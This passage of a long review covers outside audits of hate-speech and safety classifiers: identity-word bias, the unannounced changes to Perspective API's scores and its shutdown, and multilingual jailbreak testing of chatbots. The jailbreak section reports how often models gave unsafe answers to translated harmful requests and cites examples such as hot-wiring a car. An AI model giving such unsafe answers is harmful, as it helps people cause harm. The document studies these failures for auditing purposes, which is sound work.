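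Some group samples were small. Civil Comments supplied only 130 texts about Latino people, half of them harmless. If a service flags 10% of 65 harmless texts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so modest differences between groups in that collection may be due to chance.

### When a different threshold would help

Perspective and Google made very different errors on ToxiGen. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences but flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC was 0.829, so it usually scored hateful sentences higher than harmless ones, but most of the hateful ones were still below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch many more. As a rough guide, if the two sets of scores formed bell curves of equal width, there would be a threshold at which both error rates were about 25%.

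Google's service missed 35.5% and wrongly flagged 39.1%, with an AUC of 0.650. On the same assumption, the best balanced threshold would give error rates of about 39% each, slightly worse than its existing results. Reducing both kinds of error would require a better score, which normally means a better classifier.

A lower threshold can fix Perspective's fault on ToxiGen, but an app has to apply the same threshold to everything its users write. On HateXplain, Perspective flagged 42.3% of harmless posts, and a lower threshold would flag more. A developer would have to test a new threshold on a sample of the app's own traffic before using it.

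Hartmann and colleagues found that AUC was often higher than accuracy, which suggests that poorly placed thresholds caused some of the errors. They criticize most providers for leaving customers to choose thresholds with little guidance. Jigsaw gave more help than the others, including a warning that a comment scoring 0.9 isn't necessarily more toxic than one scoring 0.7. The score expresses how likely readers are to find the comment toxic, not how severe it is.

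### Swapping identity words

Comparisons between groups can mislead if the texts about one group are harder to judge or have worse labels. The second experiment avoided this by changing only the word for the group. The researchers drew up 34 pairs of words, such as "gay" and "straight", "Jews" and "Christians", or "women" and "men". They put these into simple template sentences to make 25,738 sentence pairs, half of them toxic, and made another 9,190 pairs from HateXplain posts. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the sentence about the marginalized group from the score of the other sentence. A negative result means the service rated the sentence about the marginalized group as more hateful.

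LGBTQIA+ words had the worst results overall, with negative results for every service in both sets. Sentences containing "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+". Amazon's service had the largest gaps for Muslim and Jewish people, though they disappeared in sentences that were hateful anyway. Scores can't go above 1, so if other words have already pushed a score close to 1, the identity word can't raise it much. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about disabled people, because the templates didn't mention them and HateXplain supplied only 31 pairs.

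This test requires someone to judge only whether both versions of a sentence deserve the same score, not whether either is hateful. The result still depends on the comparison word. Averaged over the services, "Being Black is fun" and "Being LGBTQIA+ is fun" both scored 0.31. The researchers compared the first with "Being White is fun", which scored 0.33, and the second with "Being Straight is fun", which scored 0.25. The method shows a small advantage for Black people and a disadvantage for LGBTQIA+ people, although the sentences about these two groups got the same score. The finding that Latino and Asian people faced little bias also depends on a comparison with "white", a word that may raise scores because it is common in racist writing.

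A user also can't tell from an average gap whether a post would be blocked. At a threshold of 0.5, a rise in score from 0.45 to 0.55 would get a post blocked, but a larger rise from 0.1 to 0.3 would not.

### Estimating each word's contribution

For the third experiment, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score. It hides different combinations of words, sends each altered text to the service and records how the score changes. Suppose a sentence scores 0.8 with both "gay" and "stupid" visible, 0.5 with only "gay", 0.2 with only "stupid" and 0.1 with neither. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 if "stupid" is hidden and by 0.6 if it is visible, so "gay" contributes the average, 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.2 for "stupid". Together the two words account for the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.8, and the identity word evidently affects the classifier's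 score more than the insult does.

A 20-word sentence has more than a million combinations of hidden and visible words, so SHAP software tries only some of them. Even so, the method needs so many queries that the researchers applied it only to the services' mistakes on HateXplain and ToxiGen, and that still took more than a million queries.

Identity words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among those that raised scores most in harmless texts that the services had flagged. Words with pleasant associations, such as "lucky", "health" and "brave", often lowered scores in hateful texts that the services had missed. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 wrong flags and 1,086 misses, with each word's estimated contribution to the score marked, and sorted them by type of error. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's wrong flags but only 6% of Perspective's. Google's most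 common type, at 35%, was text that described a hateful topic without endorsing it. Other wrongly flagged texts argued against hate or used reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves.

Casper and colleagues' warning about explanations based on queries applies here. A classifier may react oddly to a sentence with hidden words, which a user wouldn't write. The researchers also analysed only mistakes, so they can't show that identity words weighed more heavily in these than in the texts the services judged correctly. Their sorting of errors depended partly on SHAP, so it isn't an independent check. They counted a wrong flag as a reaction to a neutral mention of a group if SHAP had highlighted only the identity word and the rest of the sentence was neutral. The swaps are better evidence that the services relied on identity words, because they used complete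 sentences, both harmless and hateful.

### Causes, policies and versions

Hartmann and colleagues think the services learned to associate identity words with hate because those words appear mostly in hateful training examples. In the HateXplain dataset, for example, 85% of the sentences containing one of their neutral identity words were labeled as hate, and for words about Muslims the share was 97%. A classifier trained on such data could reduce its errors by treating the word itself as a sign of hate. But the researchers couldn't see the five services' training data, so they couldn't test this explanation.

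Google's results may have a different cause. Its service scores 16 categories, including ordinary topics such as religion, health, finance and politics. If the researchers included topic scores when they took the maximum, harmless sentences about Jews or disabled people would have scored high because of their subject. This would fit the words that SHAP picked out in Google's wrong flags, such as "mormon", "hindu", "weapon" and "tax". Google also wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, yet swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference, which puzzled the researchers. Topic scores would explain this too, because a religion score would be high for both words.

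The researchers report that Google's false positive rate stayed high when they tried other combinations of categories, which is evidence against this explanation. In the workshop version, Hartmann and colleagues call the result puzzling and say they can't entirely rule out a mistake of their own. Another auditor could settle the question by publishing the score for each category. If the topic scores are responsible, a developer could remove much of the problem by ignoring them, without retraining.

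Some of the recorded errors may be disagreements about what counts as hate. When the two researchers read the texts recorded as wrongly flagged, they judged between 2% and 13% of them to be hateful, depending on the service. They also judged 7% to 12% of the texts recorded as misses to be harmless, and were unsure about many more. The labels may also differ from the services' own policies. Perspective mainly measures toxicity, which usually means rude or disrespectful language that drives people out of a discussion. A politely worded racist claim might score low on that measure even if the classifier is working correctly, but this would still be a problem for a platform that relies on it to remove hate speech. The researchers report that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI didn't give detailed definitions of hate speech for their models, so an outsider couldn't relabel the texts to match.

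The researchers also could not tell exactly which models they had tested. Amazon and Microsoft disclosed neither a model version nor a date. The team ran the first two experiments in March and April 2024 and repeated them in June and July with consistent results, so a major change to the models in between is unlikely.

### A study with the opposite ranking

In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested the OpenAI, Perspective and Google services and one from the AI company Clarifai. They ranked OpenAI's as the least fair and Google's as the fairest. Hartmann and colleagues had found OpenAI's the least biased in the word swaps and Google's the least accurate overall.

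The two teams measured different things. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity, which compares groups' flag rates regardless of whether the flags are correct, and conditional statistical parity, which makes the same comparison only among texts that share some relevant feature. Neither measure detects errors that affect all groups equally. If a filter flags at least 95% of the posts about every group, the gap in flag rates can't exceed 5 percentage points, even if most of those posts are harmless. A filter that makes no errors will have a gap of 20 points if 40% of the posts about one group and 20% of the posts about another are hateful.

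Google's high flagging rate may explain the reversal. On HateXplain it flagged 96% of the hateful posts and 77% of the harmless ones, which leaves little room for differences between groups. A regulator who relied on demographic parity alone could favour a service that blocks much legitimate speech about all groups.

Achara and Chhabra also checked whether slightly rewording a text changed the services' verdicts, and found that it sometimes did. Like the word swaps, this test doesn't require agreement on which texts are hateful. If a service flags a sentence but passes a faithful paraphrase, one of the two verdicts must be wrong under any sensible policy.

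### What has replaced these services

The 2024 scores are now mostly of historical interest. Microsoft deprecated Azure Content Moderator in February 2024, a month before the audit began, and will retire it on March 15, 2027. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, returns several severity levels instead of a yes or no. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, it also handles multiple languages, while the old classifiers handled only English. OpenAI released its current moderation model in September 2024, a month after the audit's last queries. Jigsaw has announced the end of Perspective, the subject of *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026).

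The June 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis includes OpenAI's newer model and 14 others, most of them specialist safety classifiers. They classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written prompts) and 450 from XSTest. No classifier was best for every purpose. Some caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones. The headline ranking gives the three collections equal weight, so XSTest's 450 prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083.

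NVIDIA, the partner in the comparison, made four of the 15 models, including *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026), which it released for commercial use nine days before the results appeared. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it published its prompts, so others can repeat most of the work. Still, NVIDIA had an interest in which tests the organizers chose, because its own models were in the ranking.

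Some of the models take their policy from a prompt, and Artificial Analysis also wrote those policies. For Google's ShieldGemma, it wrote a single guideline that covers more than the four kinds of harm Google advertises for the model. A low score for such a model could therefore reflect the tester's wording or a task the makers never intended. The same mismatch between labels and policy complicated the 2024 audit, but here anyone can read the policy and try a different one.

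Other recent comparisons suggest that current classifiers still miss a lot of harmful content. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 open models on 79,331 samples. The best, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen Guard, caught 84% of harmful items and beat models three and five times its size. The ranking weights misses more heavily than wrong flags, and a classifier that flagged everything would have perfect recall. *GuardEval* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores, averaged across classes, of 0.64 for OpenAI's moderator and 0.61 for Llama Guard. The team's own model scored 0.83, but on a benchmark the team had built.

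These figures cannot be compared with the 2024 error rates to measure progress, because the test material is different. The Artificial Analysis comparison also gives no results by group, so it does not show whether newer classifiers still flag text too readily because it contains identity words.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective as a baseline, on hateful and reclaimed uses of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had labelled the examples. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The moderation systems had no clear advantage over the general-purpose models. Chance and Chang argue that outsiders need to see a system's policy to correct such errors, but that adding a definition to the prompt isn't enough, because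 the system also has to infer from context who is speaking and why.

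## A decade of outside research on Perspective API

The 2024 query tests measured Perspective at only one point in its almost ten years of operation. Outside researchers used it in hundreds of papers over that time, often on the same texts. Comparing their results reveals faults that no single test could find, most importantly that the classifier changed without notice.

Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. Google's announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, called it an "early-stage technology" and aimed it at news sites, many of which had closed their comment sections because sorting comments took too much time and money. The service was free and grew to cover 18 languages. According to Jigsaw (2021), it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says demand for a standalone tool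 of this kind has fallen and offers no help with moving to another tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. David Hartmann, who also led the 2024 tests, wrote it with nine colleagues. They searched three databases and found 768 records. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they obtained the full text of 397 papers. Hartmann read the passages around each mention of Perspective, or the whole paper where those were unclear, and kept 229. The team found 12 more through citations in the datasets it was collecting.

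In 83 of the papers, researchers tested Perspective against other classifiers or human labels. Another 18 were critiques. The remaining 140 used Perspective as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. A language model also sorted the same passages, and its labels for the type of use matched Hartmann's in only 80% of cases. Hartmann rechecked the disagreements and changed just three labels. A second human reader might have classified some papers differently, so the counts are approximate.

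### What a score meant

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, studied Perspective through interviews and Jigsaw's public documents, including its instructions to the people who labelled the training data. Those instructions also counted a comment as toxic if it was "otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave or stop sharing their views. Under the first definition a comment has to be both rude and off-putting, but under the instructions either was enough. A rude joke that everyone enjoys, or a courteous message that drives people away, is therefore toxic only under the instructions. An auditor can't tell which definition to judge the scores by.

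Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 90 words of English. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum for this limit, which the published documentation doesn't mention. A researcher who doesn't know about it will record a long post with a threat in its last paragraph as harmless. Outsiders who suspect a limit can find it by adding an insult to the end of longer and longer harmless texts until the insult no longer changes the score.

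The scores are hard to interpret even for short texts. Jigsaw describes a score as the likelihood that a reader would find the comment toxic, but it normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. Few forums are like that. If a score s is accurate on such a balanced set, then on a forum where a share p of comments is toxic, the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are

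[s / (1 − s)] × [p / (1 − p)],

provided that the toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in the balanced set. A score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced set. Where 5% of comments are toxic, the odds fall to about 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%. Where 1% are toxic, the probability is 8%.

People's judgments don't match the scores well either. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic. Setting a separate threshold for each participant raised accuracy by 86%, so some of this gap comes from disagreement among readers.

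Many researchers used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech or political incivility. One team compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgments of incivility. They tried every threshold and none gave an F1 score above 0.33, so the toxicity score is a poor measure of incivility in that setting.

### Scoring the same text twice

Jigsaw numbered its early releases, and Rieder and Skop found a version 6 of the toxicity model from August 2018. The service now gives users no version number and no way to call an old version. Jigsaw announces some updates in an online group, but it has said there that it can't announce them all.

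Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of these updates. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue a text in a toxic way. Its makers had scored the sentences with Perspective by September 2020, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023.

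In the original release, 21,744 prompts scored above 0.5, the threshold for calling a prompt toxic. In 2023 only 11,676 did. The paper reports a 49% decrease, but its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The score for a prompt containing the word "assloads" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The model that Rieder and Skop described turned whole words into numbers. In 2022, a paper from Perspective's developers presented a new generation that works with individual characters, which could make it easier to spot a swear word inside a longer word. This may explain part of the change, but outsiders can't confirm it from the scores.

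The drop is also large partly because the collection's makers chose sentences by their original scores. Very toxic sentences are rare on the web, so a search for 25,000 with scores above 0.75 will also pick up many harmless ones that the classifier misjudged. A later version that makes different mistakes will give those sentences lower scores, even if it is no more lenient overall. By 2023, only 5,228 sentences still scored above 0.75. The 46% figure is therefore a poor guide to how scores changed for ordinary comments.

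Scores also fell for text that nobody had selected in this way. A paper from late 2022 presented UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, and reported 33.2% on a measure based on the most toxic of several continuations of each prompt. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months later, they got 23.6%. Someone who copied the method and scored its output in 2023 could have reported an improvement of almost 10 percentage points even though the output was no less toxic.

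The updates also changed how models ranked against each other. HELM, a public comparison of language models run at Stanford, had stored Perspective scores for text written by 37 models added at different times. Rescoring that text in April 2023 changed the share rated toxic for 13 models and the rank of 24. In the ranking, which starts with the least toxic model, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The company's text-davinci-002 dropped three places although its share stayed at 10.1%.

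Models in that part of the ranking had such similar scores that a small change could move one many places, so their order would be fragile even with a stable classifier. The top of the ranking barely changed. Most of the models there came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues worked. Models that joined HELM shortly before the rescoring kept their old results, which suggests that the update came before they joined. It also makes random variation between queries an unlikely explanation for the changes in other models' scores.

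Combining old and new scores can also distort results. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many sorted the prompts by their published scores but used new scores for the continuations. By the 2023 scores, almost half of the prompts originally rated toxic were non-toxic, and a language model is less likely to continue a non-toxic prompt with abuse. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic with this mix of scores than when the prompts were rescored too.

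Benchmark organizers can keep a small, fixed control set of texts, send it to Perspective API whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the results have changed. About one in ten prompts in RealToxicityPrompts changed label, so a control set of 30 random prompts would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one that changed. An update that changes one label in 100 takes about 300 texts to detect with 95% probability, though comparing scores is more sensitive than comparing labels. A control set can't restore the old version, which only the API's owner can keep available by offering version pinning.

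### Looking for causes without the training data

Soon after the launch, users noticed high scores for harmless sentences about identity. One was "I am a gay black woman", according to Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. Google's machine learning lesson *Pinpointing the Bias* reports that an audit of the training data found toxic labels on most comments containing terms for race, religion or gender. Jigsaw then balanced the data by adding Wikipedia articles that contained such terms, which it treated as harmless. Outsiders had measured the error, but explaining and correcting it required the owner's access to the training data.

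Researchers later found that Perspective also gives too many high scores to African American English. This has at least three possible causes. The workers who labelled the comments may have mistaken the dialect for rudeness, the instructions may have led them to judge tone without considering dialect, or the comments may have come from places where people used the dialect mostly in arguments. Fixing the problem would mean changing the workers, the instructions or the comments, depending on the cause. To tell the causes apart, an auditor would need individual labels with information about who gave them, a sample to relabel under new instructions, and the training text. Experiments elsewhere have found that raters' backgrounds and beliefs affect what they call toxic, so the first cause is plausible. But Jigsaw didn't release the records needed to test it for Perspective's main model.

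Nogara and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective gave German higher toxicity scores than other languages in Twitter conversations. The German tweets could simply have been ruder, but the team found the same pattern in random Wikipedia summaries, where rudeness is an unlikely explanation. That is strong evidence of a fault in the classifier, but they too could only suggest that it came from the training data or the model.

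### What Jigsaw disclosed

Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw was more open than most classifier owners. It published its labelling instructions, advice on thresholds and a model card, a short document that gives a model's intended uses and test results. It reported the problem with identity terms in a paper and ran a public competition to reduce it. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* describes a data set with individual labels from almost 9,000 people, which allows anyone to study how raters disagree. Jigsaw also advised against fully automated moderation because the models would always make some mistakes.

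This openness had limits. Rieder and Skop found only one public model card, for the English toxicity model, and couldn't tell exactly what was in the private dataset used to train the main models. They also noticed that Jigsaw communicated less about the project after a promising start, and asked in 2021 what would happen if Google ended it.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* acknowledges that its criticism may make Perspective look worse than closed competitors, for which no comparable evidence exists. It also cites tests in which Perspective detected hate speech in real-world posts very poorly, but still better than academic models did.

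Jigsaw also had good reasons to keep retraining. People invent new slurs and coded expressions, which a classifier frozen in 2017 would miss, and the first version would still give high toxicity scores to harmless statements about being gay. Version pinning would have let publishers use the newest model while researchers finished a study on an older one. Keeping several versions running would have cost Jigsaw money, and some customers might have stayed on a biased version for years. Running the old and new versions side by side for a fixed period, with a dated list of changes, would have avoided most of these problems.

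### Filtering and grading with the same classifier

Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that Perspective had become the standard way to evaluate toxicity in language models, and that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all used it. Vasserman added that developers might also use it to remove toxic text from their training data.

A developer who uses Perspective both to filter training data and to score the model's output can hide Perspective's errors. If Perspective wrongly flags many harmless posts in African American English, the developer removes them and the language model learns less of the dialect. The model then rarely writes in the dialect, so Perspective flags little of its output and the developer sees a good result. To notice the loss, someone has to test the model with human readers or an unrelated classifier. The reviewers cite earlier work showing that filters of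 this kind remove more text by and about minority groups, but they say they haven't measured how much the whole cycle increases the original errors.

### Ten requirements for a replacement

The review proposes ten requirements for shared measurement tools, each based on something that went wrong with Perspective.

| Requirement | What it asks for | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A named version behind every result | Scores changed without notice |
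| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where that stops | Researchers used toxicity scores to measure hate speech and incivility |
| Context | Information about the speaker, the target and earlier messages | Replies to hate and reclaimed slurs received high scores |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree | Scores matched no real frequency |
| Languages | Separate test results for each language | Performance was uneven |
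| Independence | Open-source code, no control by one company, and no grading of models trained on the tool's own labels | Perspective filtered data and graded the results |
| Transparency | Open weights, training data and labelling instructions | Nobody outside could trace biases |
| Legitimacy | A definition developed with affected communities, with disagreements on record | Jigsaw merged raters' views into one label |
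| Accountability | Regular independent audits and a public record of fixes | Systematic errors went undetected |
| Sustainability | Several funders | One company could end the service |

Reproducibility, validity and transparency would help an outside auditor most, because they let the auditor repeat a test, know what counts as an error and look for its cause. Reproducibility also takes little work. EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used open-source testing tool, already gives each test a version number that contributors raise when they make a change that affects results.

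Some of the requirements conflict with privacy or security. A tool that considers who is speaking to whom has to collect more personal data, and publishing the backgrounds of raters may reveal who they are. Open weights suit a tool for measuring rudeness, but they would help attackers get past a filter that blocks weapons instructions.

The reviewers conclude that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. They fault open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on reproducibility because users supply the policy in a prompt and rarely keep track of its wording. That criticism is too harsh, because a researcher who saves the weights, prompt and threshold can repeat the measurement years later, which was never possible with Perspective. Funding and maintenance are harder problems. The reviewers don't estimate the cost, and they note that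 research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance.

### What the archived scores allow

Between May 22 and August 28, 2026, the reviewers sent about 6.2 million texts from 77 public datasets to Perspective and obtained scores for 5,897,618 of them. Most of the texts that failed were in languages Perspective doesn't support. For each text, the archive they released contains scores for toxicity and five narrower categories, the time of the query and an identifier. It doesn't contain the texts, so users have to fetch them from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

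Many of the datasets have human labels, so researchers will still be able to calculate Perspective's AUC and its error rates at any threshold. They can also run a new classifier on the same texts and compare the two. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can extend the comparison between 2020 and 2023 to 2026. It also includes 89,483 of Jigsaw's template sentences with different identity terms, so some word-swap tests will still be possible. Averages over the whole archive would be misleading, however, because about a third of the scores are for Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published and on which Perspective had its best results in 2024.

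After the closure, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective. Researchers won't be able to test new slang, hide words one at a time to see which ones matter, or add a new language model to a benchmark that depends on Perspective. They could train another classifier to imitate the archived scores, but they couldn't check whether it matches Perspective on texts outside the archive.

The archive doesn't identify the model version behind each score either, and Jigsaw may have updated the model during the 14 weeks of queries. The reviewers may have accidentally created a partial test for such updates by separately scoring two public copies of each of two German datasets, GAHD and AustroTox. Up to 12,977 texts therefore have two scores. If the copies were scored on different days and the scores for the same text differ, the German model probably changed in between. Matching scores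 would be evidence of stability only for German and only between those dates.

The reviewers have asked Jigsaw to release the model weights and the annotation records where it has the right to do so. They point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta handed to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of shutting it down. With the weights, researchers could keep scoring new texts and examine how the model reaches its results. The annotation records might help them find out why the model treats dialects and languages differently.

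## Tests in other languages and countries

Most of the tests described so far used English. An outsider who wants to know whether a filter works in Kenya or Japan faces two kinds of distribution shift, which require different tests.

A filter that blocks a request for hot-wiring instructions in English but not in Thai has made an error, because the same policy applies in both languages. In other cases the policy changes between countries because laws or customs differ. Canada's AI safety institute found an example while testing chatbots in Cantonese, as Vij, Chua and colleagues report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026). One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help with copyright violations, concerned *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The poem's Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016, but an answer that is harmless in Canada could help someone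 break the law in Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death and Eliot's runs until the end of 2035.

A translated English test set measures only the effect of changing the language. The translated prompts keep their English labels, so a prompt marked harmful stays marked harmful wherever the test is run. The set also omits harms that its English-speaking writers didn't think of, such as local slurs.

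The effect of language is hard to measure with translated prompts. The Canadian testers translated prompts into formal Farsi, although people may chat with a computer in informal Farsi, which is very different. The Farsi prompts also kept some English names, so they mixed two scripts that run in opposite directions. Machine translation into Cantonese kept producing Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct it heavily.

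### Separating the causes of a failure

Researchers usually report a jailbreak success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. If a chatbot's rate is 10% in English and 20% in Swahili, the chatbot may be worse at Swahili than its competitors, or Swahili may be hard for all of them. A few badly translated requests could also explain the gap.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests translated into nine other languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They sent the requests to 16 models from five families that they class as closed: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Most of the models ran at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language,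 producing 1.9 million responses in total. Many of the models were small, cheap ones that their makers have since replaced, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current products.

The analysis uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Here the students are model configurations, the questions are harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a correct answer. In the simplest version,

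P(safe) = σ(θ − β),

where θ is the model's ability to respond safely, β is the difficulty of the request, and σ is the sigmoid function, which here turns the difference into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a safe answer is 50%. If ability is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is 2 points lower, 12%. A model that happens to receive harder requests therefore isn't marked down for it.

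The researchers added a number α for each request, which measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones, and three terms for language:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

- δ is the change in one model's ability when it works in that language instead of English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every model.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in that language, beyond γ.

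All three terms are zero in English. Suppose α is 1 and a model's ability exceeds a request's difficulty by 2 in English, so it answers safely 88% of the time. If it answers safely only 62% of the time in Swahili, the difference has shrunk to 0.5. We can tell which term is responsible by comparing this result with the others. If every model does worse on nearly every Swahili request, the cause is γ. If only this model does worse, the cause is δ. If every model does worse on this request but not on others, the cause is τ, and someone should check the translation.

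Separating τ from γ requires assumptions, because adding 1 to every τ in a language and subtracting 1 from γ would leave all the predictions unchanged. The researchers chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all languages, kept τ close to zero for those, and assumed that most other values of τ were small. In simulations, their method of choosing the 40 usually worked well, but it did worse than a random choice when half the requests had a gap and all the gaps were in the same direction.

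These choices barely affected the ranking of models, but they did change the list of problem requests. When the researchers used another language instead of English as the reference, the lists of the 100 largest gaps overlapped by only a little more than half. An auditor could use such a list to decide which translations to check first, but not as a list of proven faults.

The full model predicted results quite well in a language it hadn't seen (AUC 0.875). But for a new family of models, it did slightly worse than a simple table of how often other models had answered each request safely in each language (0.834 against 0.863). An outsider auditing a new company's product may do just as well with the table.

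### More failures in English

Earlier studies had found that chatbots are less safe in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Zhang and colleagues found the same for several GPT models, but 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

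The 22 configurations are not independent, because they include the same models at different settings. With one setting per model, the pattern appeared in 6 of 16 models. It also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second test set, XSafety, but eight GPT configurations showed it only on XSafety and eight Grok configurations showed it only on the first set. Whether a model is less safe in English therefore depends partly on the test.

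One possible explanation is that Grok didn't understand the Bengali requests, but the researchers found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of its answers. Another is that requests written in English lose some of their force in translation. The researchers consider this unlikely, partly because the pattern recurred on XSafety, whose makers used Google Translate instead of human translators. But a request can lose force in either kind of translation, so the recurrence doesn't rule this explanation out.

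Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations had a large effect. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems. Six of the 50 largest gaps involved severe mistranslations. In one, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and in another, "roofie a drink" became "steal a drink". The scoring rewards refusals, so a model that harmlessly explains how to warm up a car may be marked as failing.

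Some perfectly translated requests also meant something different to readers. The native speakers looked at 30 such requests with very large gaps and found a cultural mismatch in 12. Some mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, and others sounded less threatening or more formal than in English. The English originals had faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one from someone who wanted to stop criminals using their credit card.

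The study tests whole systems and scores only their final answers, so Grok's results don't show that its maker, xAI, has a classifier that works badly in English. An outsider would need access to the classifier itself, or a way to switch it off, to learn that.

### Two multilingual classifiers

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open-weight classifier from the company Astroware AI that checks prompts before they reach a chatbot. The developers wanted it to work in 46 languages, but at first they translated only the harmful half of their training data, so the classifier learned to treat text in non-Latin scripts as dangerous. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. An outsider who tested it only on harmful prompts would have missed these false alarms and concluded that it worked extremely well in Chinese.

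The developers responded by translating each harmful prompt together with a harmless one on the same topic. They tested the result on PolyGuardPrompts, a collection of about 29,000 items in 17 languages. They report scores by language group, but Arabic, Hindi and Thai are each the only language from their group in this test. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmless prompts flagged, followed by the percentage of harmful prompts missed.

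| Language | Smaller model (0.8 billion parameters) | Larger model (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 / 0.3 | 16.1 / 0.3 |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2 / 1.0 | 12.7 / 1.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 / 1.4 | 17.6 / 1.9 |
| Arabic | 22.9 / 2.0 | 17.8 / 2.6 |
| Hindi | 68.5 / 5.8 | 60.7 / 9.3 |
| Thai | 62.7 / 8.7 | 52.6 / 12.0 |

On the same test, the smaller model misses harmful prompts more often in every other language than in English, and about 19 times as often in Hindi. Outside Hindi and Thai, it flags harmless prompts about as often as in English or less often. The developers instead conclude that it flags far too much in every other language but misses less harm than in English. They compare its results with its error rates on seven different English benchmarks, where it flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Outside Hindi and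 Thai, most of the difference from 4.3% therefore comes from the choice of test.

As with Google's service on ToxiGen, changing the threshold wouldn't be enough to fix the classifier. With a higher threshold, it would flag fewer harmless Hindi prompts but still miss at least 5.8% of the harmful ones.

The cause is unclear. Script alone can't explain it, because Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic also use non-Latin scripts and have false positive rates close to that of English. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples, saying the Indic and Southeast Asian groups had the smallest shares. Their figures contradict this, because harmful prompts made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the training data for those two groups, but only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

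Since the weights are public, an outsider could send the classifier ordinary Hindi and Thai remarks about the weather or cooking. If it flags those, the language or script is raising the score. If it flags only harmless questions about weapons or drugs, it has probably learned to recognize the topic but not to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

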